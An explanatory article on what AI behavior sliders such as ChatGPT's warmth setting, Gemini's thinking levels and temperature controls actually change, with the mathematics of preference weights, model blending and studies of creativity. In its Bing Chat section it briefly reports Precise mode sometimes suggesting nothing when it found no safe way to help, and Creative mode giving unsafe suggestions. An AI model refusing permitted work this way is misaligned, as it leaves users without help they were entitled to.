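# Whether users understand what AI behavior sliders change

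## What an AI behavior slider is and what it means to understand one

An AI behavior slider is a labeled setting that lets a user ask for more or less of a trait in an AI system's behavior. Some are graded, like a volume control, but most have only a few steps. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has had a warmth slider since December 2025, with the positions More, Default and Less.

Suppose a woman who will soon show a business plan to investors moves this setting to Less because she wants criticism and expects a cooler assistant to give her more of it. To choose well, she would have to know whether the replies do become cooler, by how much, and whether cooler replies are also more critical. She would also have to know whether the replies change in other ways, such as becoming shorter, less accurate, or more pessimistic about a sound plan. She might also wonder whether the setting affects the letter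 to investors that she has ChatGPT draft for her. OpenAI has answered that last question for a neighboring setting, which gives the chatbot a whole personality. On its help page about ChatGPT personalities, OpenAI says that emails, code and résumés take their style from the user's instructions and not necessarily from the personality, which a user would be unlikely to guess from the menu.

### Settings on offer in late 2026

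ChatGPT has the clearest examples. The broadcaster Kim Komando described its menu in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (October 2026) and recommended turning everything down for work. The "Base style and tone" setting offers a default and six personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Below it are four "Characteristics" (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji), each with the same three steps. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reports that OpenAI added these four after users complained that its newer models sounded less friendly.

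Google's Gemini has a different kind of stepped control. In October 2026, Google began offering Low, Medium and High "thinking levels" in place of a single extended-thinking option, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026). Gemini may also get true sliders. In July, reporters who took apart Google's Android app found unfinished sliders for the speed, energy, warmth and formality of Gemini's voice, according to Android Authority's *Gemini gets ready to let you fine-tune its voice models* (2026). The sliders did not yet control anything, and Google does not seem to have launched them since.

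Anthropic, by contrast, is removing the ready-made Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles from its assistant, Claude. It directs users instead to "skills", which they switch on by command, or to instructions in their own words (*Styles are moving to skills*). Meta's Muse is an agent that acts for its user by sending emails or buying things, and its control concerns conduct more than tone. Users can choose how often Muse checks in with them, though purchases need approval every time (*Muse Now Available in the UK*, 2026). Choosing fewer check-ins comes close to choosing a setting labeled "less cautious".

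Some of these labels are easier for users to check than others. Anyone can count emoji or requests for approval, but warmth is a matter of judgment, and two people may judge it differently.

### What can lie behind a label

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, computing a probability for every candidate at each step. Some settings change only how the software uses those probabilities to pick a word. The best known is temperature, a sampling parameter that makes unlikely words more or less likely to be picked.

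A setting may instead add text to the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. Moving a warmth control to More could add an instruction to use a kind and friendly tone, without changing the model itself.

A setting can also send the user's request to a different model. Models from a single company can differ in manner as well as ability. Mehrotra (2026), in *Anthropic confirms Claude acts differently depending on your language*, reports that a study by Anthropic found that Claude's tone varies with the model and with the language a person types in. A product may also use a competitor's model. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reports that Elon Musk said in October 2026 that his Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

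Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces, while the model runs. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that is associated with a trait such as caution. The software then adds or subtracts a multiple of that direction, and the slider's position can set the multiple.

Finally, a provider can change the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. One method, weight interpolation, is to train separate models for different objectives, such as brevity and thoroughness, and average their parameters in the proportions the slider sets. Another is to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, with a preference weight for each objective that sets its importance relative to the others.

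A label such as "more creative" could describe any of these: a higher temperature, a hidden instruction to give imaginative answers, a model that is good at writing fiction, a steering direction found in poems, or a blend weighted toward a model trained on stories. The five would behave differently, and users can't tell from the word "creative" which one a slider uses.

Providers rarely say which mechanism they use. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* invites users to "fine-tune" the chatbot's responses, in the everyday rather than the technical sense of the word, and does not name a mechanism. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* explains to developers how to give an agent a personality through the system prompt and calls this similar to ChatGPT's presets. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the presets also work by adding hidden text. Anthropic has been more explicit about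 the "output styles" in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Output styles* stated in 2025 that the default style is the existing system prompt.

The model can also change while the user's setting stays the same. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT's chat tab in October 2026, paying subscribers got a model named Sol and users on the Free and Go plans got a lighter one, Luna, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers*. So two people who both choose Less warmth may be adjusting different models. Later that month, OpenAI made the default replies for Free and Go users shorter and less flattering, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. More and Less are steps away from a default, so changing the default may well change what they do. A person who had learned from experience what Less does would then have to relearn it.

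### Three tests of understanding

Whether a setting works involves three questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether it has its intended effect, a change in the trait that the label names. The second is whether it has side effects, changes in traits that the label does not name. The third is whether the user can predict both before choosing. For example, a warmth setting might make the AI warmer but less accurate, and the user might foresee only the added warmth.

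Even the intended effect is harder to check at home than it looks. Komando suggests running the same prompt before and after changing ChatGPT's settings. Her prompt asks for the three weakest points of a draft and forbids praise, so it would draw blunt criticism at any setting. A difference between two single replies could also be chance. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, the editor Graham Barlow told ChatGPT under several combinations of settings that Christmas was a few days away, and concluded that the controls do what their labels say. The replies did sound different, but between the warmest and coolest versions he changed the base personality as well as warmth and enthusiasm, so the comparison cannot show what warmth did by itself. The supposedly cool reply also still consoled him that he was in very good company if he was not yet organized.

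A setting's effect also depends on what else the user has told the model. OpenAI warns that saved memories can override or weaken a chosen personality, and that instructions during a conversation can obscure it. A user who once told ChatGPT to be supportive and then forgot may notice little change after picking the Candid personality.

The same help page shows how a personality setting might have side effects. OpenAI says there that a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates, but some of the sample answers also differ in what they assert. When a sample user asks whether she is overthinking an hour without a reply to her message, the Professional answer is yes, probably, while the Efficient answer is that she cannot conclude anything without more data. Asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the Candid version answers "not really" and the Efficient one "possible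 but limited". These are small differences in samples chosen for display, and a model can vary this much between two runs at one setting. Still, they show how hard it is to separate style from substance, since a blunt style favors a flat yes or no where a careful one would leave the question open.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe wider effects for agents. OpenAI tells developers that a personality in the system prompt helps control decision-making style as well as length and structure. According to the newer version of Anthropic's page, whoever writes a custom style in Claude Code decides whether it keeps the tool's usual coding behavior. Someone who thinks "style" means only wording would not expect that choice.

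People readily guess from a label what a slider will do. When Android Authority wrote about Gemini's unfinished voice sliders, which did nothing, its reporter found it "not too difficult to predict" their effects. He expected speed to mean words per minute and thought formality might cover both word choice and the amount of detail in a reply. Another person could just as reasonably expect a formal voice to say the same things in stiffer words, and would then be surprised by longer answers.

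ChatGPT's seven base styles and four characteristics with three steps each allow 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 567 configurations, before any memories or custom instructions. Nobody will try them all, so trial and error is a poor substitute for predicting what a configuration will do.

### Getting the order right and the amounts wrong

Predictions can be right in one way and wrong in another. Suppose researchers score the warmth of replies from 0 to 10, and a user predicts the score at each slider step before trying any.

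| Setting | Warmth the user predicts | Warmth that occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Less | 2 | 1 |
| Default | 4 | 2 |
| More | 8 | 3 |

She correctly expects More to be warmer than Default and Default to be warmer than Less. Her ranking accuracy, which measures how well her predictions order the settings regardless of the size of the changes, is therefore perfect. But her calibration, which measures how closely her predicted changes match the actual ones in size, is poor, because she expects the move from Less to More to add 6 points when it adds 2.

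The error can lead her to the wrong setting. If she wants a warmth of 4, she will choose Default based on her predictions, but it gives her 2. More is the best available choice, at 3, but she avoids it because she expects an 8. Someone can also make a smaller error in the amounts without understanding the order of the settings. A user who expects a 2 at every setting, and so no change, misjudges the move from Less to More by 2 points, compared with her 4, but he doesn't know which way the control works.

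Ranking accuracy can be measured for traits as well as settings. A user who turns warmth up could be asked to rank how much this will change the friendliness of the wording, the length of the replies, and how often the assistant agrees with her. She might rank these correctly and still badly misjudge the size of each change.

People can misjudge even the simplest of ChatGPT's controls, the one for emoji. Barlow recommended the Less position to people who never want to see an emoji in a written reply. But Komando told her readers that Less means fewer emoji, not zero, and OpenAI describes it as sparing use in chatty replies and none in informational ones. Barlow had the direction right but the amount wrong, even though emoji are easy to count. Users have less to go on with warmth and enthusiasm. When the settings came out, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT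 is* (2025) said it was unclear how much difference they would make.

When a slider's ends are labeled "More" and "Less", users can see the direction of the change from the label, so they can score well on a ranking task without knowing anything about the model. They show understanding by predicting how much the behavior will change and what side effects will follow.

### Knowing the mechanism and knowing the consequences

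Users don't need technical knowledge for this kind of understanding. A patient who cannot explain how aspirin works can still know that it relieves headaches and may upset the stomach, which is most of what she needs to decide whether to take it. Similarly, someone who has used the Friendly personality for a year may predict its replies well without ever having heard of a system prompt.

Someone can know how a slider works without knowing what effects it will have. A programmer may know exactly how temperature changes the odds of each word but not whether readers will find the resulting stories more original. Someone who writes a hidden instruction to "be warm" still has to run the model to find out whether it now corrects mistakes less often.

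The mechanism behind a slider matters indirectly. Knowing it helps an expert judge where to look for side effects and whether a finding about one product is likely to apply to another. If two companies offer a "warmer" setting, and one adds a sentence to the prompt while the other has retrained its model, researchers would learn little about the second setting by testing the first. Telling users which mechanism a slider uses would help researchers a good deal, but most users would still need an explanation of what the setting does.

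### Why it matters whether users can predict

People want different things from an assistant. Some want encouragement and others find it cloying, so no single default will suit everyone. Letting each person adjust the assistant's behavior seems fair, because neither the company nor the majority then decides for everyone else.

OpenAI has since relied more on this idea. On October 29, 2026, it published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, and named human agency as one of five core values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It also dropped most of its detailed style rules because, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarized it, responses should adapt to each user's preferences, as shown by the user's feedback and context. Under the new version, users may explicitly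 ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

An explicit choice deserves that weight only to the extent that the person knew what she was choosing. The woman with the business plan set warmth to Less because she wanted criticism. If she gets the same praise in flatter words, the setting records a preference for flat wording, which she never had, instead of her preference for criticism. If the setting also makes the replies less accurate, it is doubtful that she chose the errors, even though she chose the setting. Theories of consent differ on how much a person must foresee before a choice binds her, but under any of them it matters what users can predict.

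## Theory: why a preference weight does not say how much behavior will change

A provider could try to make a slider more exact by replacing More and Less with preference weights, such as 75% helpfulness and 25% caution. Even when training works perfectly, there is no mathematical reason to expect that raising the helpfulness weight from 50% to 75% would make the assistant 50% more helpful.

### The weighted sum and the average of two models

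One stage of a chatbot's training, reinforcement learning, works with scores. The model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If one reward model scores helpfulness (r₁) and another scores caution (r₂), the trainer has to combine the two scores into one. The usual way is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂,

where neither weight is negative and the two add up to 1. The version in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

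Every new pair of weights calls for another training run, which is too expensive for a slider. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed weight interpolation instead. From the same starting model, they trained one version for each reward and blended the two:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two models, and λ is the share given to the first model. (Engineers also call parameters "weights", hence the name.) Changing λ requires no further training. In tests on summarizing news, where one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy, moving λ from 0 to 1 produced much the same range of trade-offs as many separate training runs.

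In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to individual tastes. They trained models for three pairs of opposite preferences, such as concise or thorough answers, and merged them to suit each of the eight possible combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 55% of their comparisons with other methods. But the researchers only switched preferences on or off, so their experiment cannot show what a weight of 0.7 would do.

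A weight can also go into the prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a single model trained to follow a line at the start of the prompt that gives each objective a percentage. A slider could generate that line.

### A slider between helpfulness and caution

Suppose that an assistant's helpfulness h and caution c each run from 0 to 1, and that the best combinations it can reach form the quarter circle h² + c² = 1. This curve is a Pareto front, which means that the assistant can't move from any point on it to gain helpfulness without losing caution, or gain caution without losing helpfulness. The slider puts weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on caution, so the goal of training is to maximize wh + (1 − w)c. On the quarter circle, the maximum is where h/c = w/(1 − w).

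| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a weight of 0.75, the user gets 95% of the greatest possible helpfulness and less than a third of the greatest possible caution. The last step, from 0.75 to 0.9, adds only 0.05 to helpfulness and takes 0.21 from caution (calculated from unrounded values). A user who thinks of this step as a small final adjustment gives up about two thirds of the remaining caution.

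The numbers come out this way because a weight sets the most caution the trainer will give up for one unit of helpfulness. That limit is three units at w = 0.75 and nine at w = 0.9. How much helpfulness the trainer can gain within the limit depends on the shape of the front, which the user cannot see.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, compare the weight to a dial that moves the result along the front at uneven speed. In a mild case, where the front is a quarter circle, the speed is 1/(w² + (1 − w)²), which is 1 at either end of the slider and 2 in the middle.

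### How evenly real models respond

Jiang and colleagues measured how unevenly preference weights changed the behavior of a small language model that summarized Reddit posts. One reward model scored each summary's quality and another scored its faithfulness to the post. They trained the model at six evenly spaced weights and measured the distance between neighboring results. The largest distance was 5.9 times the smallest. When they instead averaged the parameters of two specialized models, the largest distance was about 161 times the smallest, so equal movements of a slider built this way could change behavior by very different amounts.

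The exact ratios are uncertain because each estimate rests on batches of 64 prompts and the model had only half a billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the model's size and short training hurt the averaging method. Neither method reliably gives even steps, and the more even method became the less even one in a simple game where an agent weighs the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Averaging gave almost perfectly even steps there, though with worse results than the agent could have achieved, while separate training gave a ratio of 17.

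For model averaging, Rame and colleagues rely on the working hypothesis that a blended model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of its two parents' scores. In the example, if one parent is fully helpful with no caution, at (1, 0), and the other is fully cautious with no helpfulness, at (0, 1), an even blend should score at least 0.5 on both traits. Its helpfulness could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.87 within the quarter circle.

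An even blend can also favor one side. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a case with only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²,
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so averaging the two solutions gives (2, 0). But the equally weighted reward is highest at (2, −0.6), because the second reward falls off four times as fast as the first in y. At the average, r₁ is −2 and r₂ is −5. At the optimum, r₁ is −3.56 and r₂ is −1.64. A user who asked for an equal balance would therefore get a model that leans heavily toward the first objective. Xie and colleagues reduce this error by training each of the models to be blended on a mixture of both rewards and converting the user's weights into different blending proportions.

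They also tested whether models respond to the weights in the right order. Their "controllability" score is the share of pairs of settings in which every reward changes in the direction the weights call for. It does not measure calibration. Rewarded soups scored a perfect 1.00 when trading helpfulness against humor, but 0.84 when trading it against harmlessness. In about one pair in six, a user who trusted the label would have ranked the settings wrongly on at least one trait.

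The clearest evidence of sudden change comes from Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025). *The Thinking Spectrum* blended models that answer directly with versions that reason at length first, at 4 and 30 billion parameters. Accuracy and answer length both changed slowly at first and then rose sharply, typically when the reasoning model's share was between 60% and 70%. In one merge reported in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), a 10% share of a second model's training was enough to remove both behaviors under study, one of which was giving misaligned answers. Merging in training on mathematics caused no such collapse.

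Other researchers report gradual change. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which also blends a direct model with a reasoning one, the main pattern in the model's internal activations had a correlation of 0.974 with the blending proportion. The paper concludes that blending is predictable and monotonic (the result keeps moving in one direction). This is compatible with what Lan and colleagues found, because activations can change steadily while the share of correct answers jumps. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) measured style directly and found that scores rose smoothly between two fine-tuned models. A warmth slider may therefore change behavior more smoothly than one that governs reasoning, although even a smooth curve can be steep in one place and nearly flat in another.

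### Units of measurement and all-or-nothing choices

In the quarter-circle example, helpfulness and caution are scored in the same units. If the helpfulness model instead gives scores twice as large, training at the "equal" setting maximizes 0.5 × 2h + 0.5 × c. The result is 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.45 for caution, where a user would expect 0.71 for each. To get an even balance, she would have to set the helpfulness weight to one third.

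Reward models' scores have no natural common unit. Jang and colleagues found that a single reward model for all preferences worked better than several, and suspected this was because separate models' scores are hard to put on one scale. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a remedy called GDPO, which standardizes each reward's contribution before adding them up, so doubling all the helpfulness scores makes no difference. But the standardized unit depends on how much the model's replies vary, which is no easier for a user to guess than the original scales.

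The shape of the front can cause worse trouble. Suppose someone asks how to open a lock without a key, and the assistant can only explain or refuse. Explaining counts as fully helpful and refusing as fully cautious. If the assistant explains in a share h of cases, its caution is 1 − h, so the front is the straight line h + c = 1. The weighted score is then

wh + (1 − w)(1 − h) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)h.

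When w is below 0.5, the last term is negative and the best policy is always to refuse. Above 0.5, the best policy is always to explain, so moving the slider changes the best policy only at the midpoint. At exactly 0.5, every mix of refusing and explaining gets the same score. *ParetoHqD* (2025) describes such ties as a flaw of weighted sums, because replies that reflect very different preferences get the same score.

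In practice, the penalty for drifting from the reference model softens the flip. A formula that Jiang and colleagues give for this kind of training can be applied to the lock question. If the original model explains half the time, the trained model explains with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(2w − 1)/β)),

where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.05, moving the slider from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the share of explanations from 2% to 98%. At β = 0.5, the same move raises it only from 40% to 60%, and even the far end of the slider leaves 12% refusals. An engineer chooses β, and the label on the slider gives no hint of it.

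When a front bends inward, there may be no setting that produces a compromise. Suppose the assistant could also give general advice about locks, which scores 0.4 on both traits. Its weighted score is 0.4 at every setting, but the better of the two extremes always scores at least 0.5, so the compromise is never chosen, even though some users would prefer it. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states the general result that fixed weights provably miss the parts of a front that bend inward. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) used weighted sums to explore a language model's trade-offs and attributes its irregular results to a similar lack of convexity.

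Some newer methods avoid fixed weights. The dynamic method just mentioned changes them during training. *MATO* (2026) uses the user's weights as an anchor but changes them as the model writes, because some preferences otherwise crowd out others. These methods may give better replies, but they make the number on the slider only a starting point for the weights the model uses.

### Traits that no slider names

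Suppose we add a third trait to the example, agreement with the user, which rises half as fast as helpfulness (a = 0.5h). Agreement then changes whenever helpfulness does, even though it has no slider and no reward model scores it.

In an effect matrix, each row is a slider, each column is a trait, and each entry is the change in that trait when the slider goes up one step. Here a step shifts the weight by 0.25, starting from the middle.

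| One step toward | Helpfulness | Caution | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful | +0.24 | −0.39 | +0.12 |
| More cautious | −0.39 | +0.24 | −0.20 |

If the labels described every change, "more helpful" would change only helpfulness and "more cautious" only caution, so every off-diagonal entry would be zero. The nonzero off-diagonal entries are side effects. In this example, the side effect on caution is larger than the intended effect on helpfulness. The section on "less cautious" settings describes a matrix of this kind that researchers have measured for 67 behaviors.

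A matrix is only accurate near the point where someone measured it. Starting from w = 0.75, the same step toward "more helpful" raises helpfulness by 0.05, lowers caution by 0.32 and raises agreement by 0.03. Users also can't add the rows to predict what happens when they move both sliders. Turning both up a step raises the two weights equally, which leaves the balance between them unchanged, so behavior stays the same. Adding the rows would suggest a loss of 0.15 in both helpfulness and caution.

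*Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) found a similar dependence on the starting point in real networks. It forecast how adding the training for one task would change a model's outputs on another. Forecasts calculated from the model about to receive the addition were accurate for small changes, but those calculated from the original pretrained model pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to the actual change. A provider that measures side effects on a base model may therefore learn little about the fine-tuned model its customers use.

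Side effects also appeared in the first experiments with weight interpolation. Rame and colleagues blended two image-captioning models, each trained on a different measure of overlap with human-written captions. As the proportion changed, one measure changed linearly and the other along a curve. Measures that neither model had trained on changed too. In image generation, training on one model of aesthetic taste also raised scores from a second. Blending in 10% or 20% of a model trained on the second taste then improved both scores. This side effect was helpful, but a user could hardly have predicted it from the labels.

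Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured the two kinds of error separately in language models. They asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, slightly more formal or much harder to read, then measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Miscalibration is how much a model over- or undershot the requested changes, and side effects are the share of the total change that went in directions nobody had requested. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, typical miscalibration fell from 0.67 to 0.46, but side effects hardly improved. Even in the best of the Llama models, side effects typically made up 0.72 of the total change. When asked only for harder text, that model also made it more formal.

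These requests used words instead of preference weights, and the measures were mechanical, such as word counts. The result still suggests that larger models get better at changing a trait by the right amount without getting much better at keeping other traits unchanged.

### Rescaling a slider

A provider can answer the complaint about uneven steps by measuring what the model does at many weights and spacing the slider's positions accordingly. Each step would then change behavior by the same amount, and users would never see the weights.

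Jiang and colleagues give a rule for choosing weights so that each slider step moves the result the same distance along the front. Let s(w) be the distance the result travels along the front as the weight rises from 0 to w, and let Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1) be the fraction of the front covered by then. For a slider with N steps, position n gets the weight at which Φ(w) = n/N. The five positions in the example would have weights of 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1. Since nobody knows the front of a real model in advance, their method alternates between training at the current weights and correcting the spacing. In the Reddit test, this cut the ratio of largest to smallest step from 5.9 to 2.9, though with wide variation between batches. Their proof that the method converges covers only the case of two objectives.

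The provider must also decide what should be equal. The table shows helpfulness and then caution at each position of the example slider under three rules.

| Position | Equal steps in weight | Equal steps along the front | Equal steps in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.95 | 0.38, 0.92 | 0.25, 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.92, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.66 |
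| 5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The last column best fits a slider labeled "more helpful", because every step adds exactly 0.25 to helpfulness. But the first step lowers caution by 0.03 and the last lowers it by 0.66, about twenty times as much. A slider can therefore have side effects that are very hard to guess even when its intended effects are well calibrated.

Covering enough settings need not take many measurements. *SLIM* (2026) fits a quadratic curve to the performance of each specialized model alone and of each pair mixed half and half, so two models need only three measurements. A quadratic would fit a gradual change in style well but would fit a jump like the one Lan and colleagues found poorly. If a score stayed at 0 up to a proportion of 0.6 and reached 1 by 0.7, the fitted curve would predict only 0.28 at 0.7.

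With enough measurements, a provider can rescale the slider to even out its steps. Rescaling can also correct for mismatched units, since the provider can put the midpoint where the measured balance is even. But it cannot create a compromise that no weight produces. On the straight front, equal steps would require something else, such as a stronger penalty for drift.

Rescaling also does not remove side effects, because it only determines which points on the front get a position on the slider. Each point keeps its own levels of caution and agreement. In the example, moving from 0.71 to 0.95 in helpfulness lowers caution by 0.39 whether the slider takes one step or ten, and changing that would require a different model.

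Retraining can help, but bringing the amount of change closer to what was requested does not necessarily reduce side effects. Chang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model further on a simpler task with two traits, reading difficulty and formality, using three different rewards.

| Training rewarded | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.99 | 0.15 |
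| The right amount only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| No side effects only | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Rewarding only the right amount more than doubled the side effects. Rewarding both the right amount and few side effects made the amounts much more accurate and kept side effects at about their original level. The original model's low side-effect figure makes it look better than it was, however, because it copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases.

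Finally, a scale that is even for one task can be uneven for another. Lan and colleagues examined the jump in their larger model by testing every hundredth between 0.6 and 0.7 on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came between 0.60 and 0.63 on the easiest set and between 0.61 and 0.65 on the middle one. On the hardest set, improvement began only at about 0.69. If a provider spaced its slider positions to produce even changes on the easiest set, most of them would fall between 0.60 and 0.63. Someone with harder problems could then move through nearly all the positions and see little change until the last.

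## Experiments on models: settings labeled "more creative"

The word "creative" has no exact definition, unlike a preference weight. A father who picks a "more creative" setting before asking for a bedtime story might want a story unlike last night's, a story unlike any he has read, or a better story. A setting that gives him one of these may not give him the others.

### What products have meant by "creative"

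Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in 2023, had three modes: Creative, Balanced and Precise. Microsoft described them by length and tone, with Precise giving shorter answers focused on search, Creative giving longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced in between. Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023) reports that a few weeks later Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, described them by purpose. He recommended Creative for generating new content, Precise for facts with as little conjecture as possible, and Balanced for speed and common tasks such as search.

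Parakhin wrote in March 2023 that Bing Chat's Creative, Balanced and Precise modes involved multiple changes, including differently trained models and different prompts (OnMSFT, 2023). In August he added that Creative and Precise ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-4, while Balanced used a mixture of models (The Decoder, *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes*, 2023). In that respect Creative and Precise had more in common with each other than with Balanced, although the three names suggest a single scale with Balanced at its midpoint.

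In an informal test published by CCStartup, Creative gave shorter and stranger suggestions, some of them unsafe or impractical, and Balanced often gave the longest answers. Precise sometimes suggested nothing if it found no safe way to do what the user wanted. Anyone who had relied on Microsoft's description would have ranked the lengths wrongly and would not have guessed that "creative" had anything to do with safety, though the test used only a few prompts and Microsoft was still adjusting the modes. Most people had little chance to learn this from experience. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* reports Parakhin's estimate that 60% to 70% of users were on Balanced, the default, and about 15% on each of the others.

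Staff and students at the University of Texas at Dallas can use a slider on the CometAI platform to set the temperature anywhere from 0.0, labeled Precise, to 1.0, labeled Creative. UT Dallas' *How to Tune Conversation Parameters* recommends 0.1 for summarizing a document and 0.9 for thinking up marketing slogans, and describes text written at low temperatures as often "more factual".

### What temperature does to the choice of a word

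A model's probabilities for the next word come from scores, which the softmax function converts:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/t) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/t).

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, t is the temperature, and the sum is over all candidate words. Suppose a story begins "The dragon lived in a", and the model scores "cave" 2, "castle" 1 and "teapot" 0.

| Temperature | cave | castle | teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
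| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes "teapot" almost twelve times as likely. "Cave" remains the most likely word at every temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "cave" every time. At very high temperatures, each word's chance approaches one third, even if the word fits the story badly.

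Equal changes in temperature, like equal changes in a preference weight, can have unequal effects. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowers the probability of "cave" by 0.20, while raising it from 1 to 2, a step twice as large, lowers it by only 0.16. Small differences also compound over a text. Over ten choices like this one, the probability that the model picks the most likely word every time is 24% at a temperature of 0.5, 1.7% at 1 and 0.1% at 2.

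The formula has no term for originality or quality. A word can have a low score because it is surprising or because it makes no sense, and a higher temperature makes both kinds of word more likely.

The formula doesn't account for truth either, so the advice to use low temperatures for facts works only when the model's highest-scoring answer is correct. Suppose the three scores belong to possible answers to a factual question, and the correct answer has a score of 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then cuts the chance of a correct answer from 24% to 12%. The user would see the same wrong answer more often and might take that consistency as a sign of accuracy.

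### A test with human readers

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the popular belief that temperature controls a model's creativity. They gave Meta's 2023 model Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. They compared the results with the story the model writes when it always picks the most likely word.

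Thirty-six people then rated 31 of the stories, five each, on five-point scales. They rated how novel and how typical each story was compared with the baseline story, as well as its cohesion (whether its sentences and events connect) and coherence (how easy it is to follow). The readers knew that a language model had written the stories but not that the temperature varied.

| Rating | Change per unit of temperature | Standard error |
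|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.308 | 0.138 |
| Difficulty of following the story | +0.240 | 0.122 |
| Typicality | −0.095 | 0.118 |
| Cohesion | −0.181 | 0.112 |

Only the changes in novelty and difficulty were statistically significant. Over the whole range from 0 to 2, a story became about 0.6 points more novel and about 0.5 points harder to follow. The standard error for novelty is large, so the true gain could plausibly be less than a tenth of a point or more than a full point. Even so, this is a modest gain for moving a slider from one end to the other, and it comes with a nearly equal increase in difficulty.

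Peeperkorn and colleagues also compared 100 stories at each temperature by computer. The wording moved away from the baseline story once the temperature reached about 0.33. The meaning changed much less, and the stories written at high temperatures covered largely the same range as those written at low ones. The researchers concluded that a higher temperature makes a small batch more likely to contain something different, but does not let the model write new kinds of stories.

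The study used a single short prompt and an old model, and readers rated at most five stories per temperature. The readers also disagreed considerably about novelty. Their agreement score was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.7, and some counted a switch to fantasy as novel while others looked at the structure or the ending. The software limited the model to the 50 most likely words at each step, because text otherwise deteriorates quickly at high temperatures. A product without that limit would probably lose coherence faster. Still, the direction of the result agrees with an earlier test by Chen and Ding, which found a limited gain from higher temperatures on a word-association task.

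### Variety, originality and usefulness

Later studies seem to reach conflicting conclusions, partly because they measure different things. Some measure variety, which is how much a model's answers to the same request differ from each other. Raising the temperature often increases variety.

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, had models write ten possible next steps at each point in a solution or story, and grouped the steps that meant the same thing. Their measure, semantic entropy, is higher when the probability is spread across more groups instead of concentrated in one. Semantic entropy rose with temperature across the models they tested. It also reflects more than wording. When human judges compared the breadth of different models' ideas, their preferences agreed with semantic entropy better than with older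 measures based on shared words.

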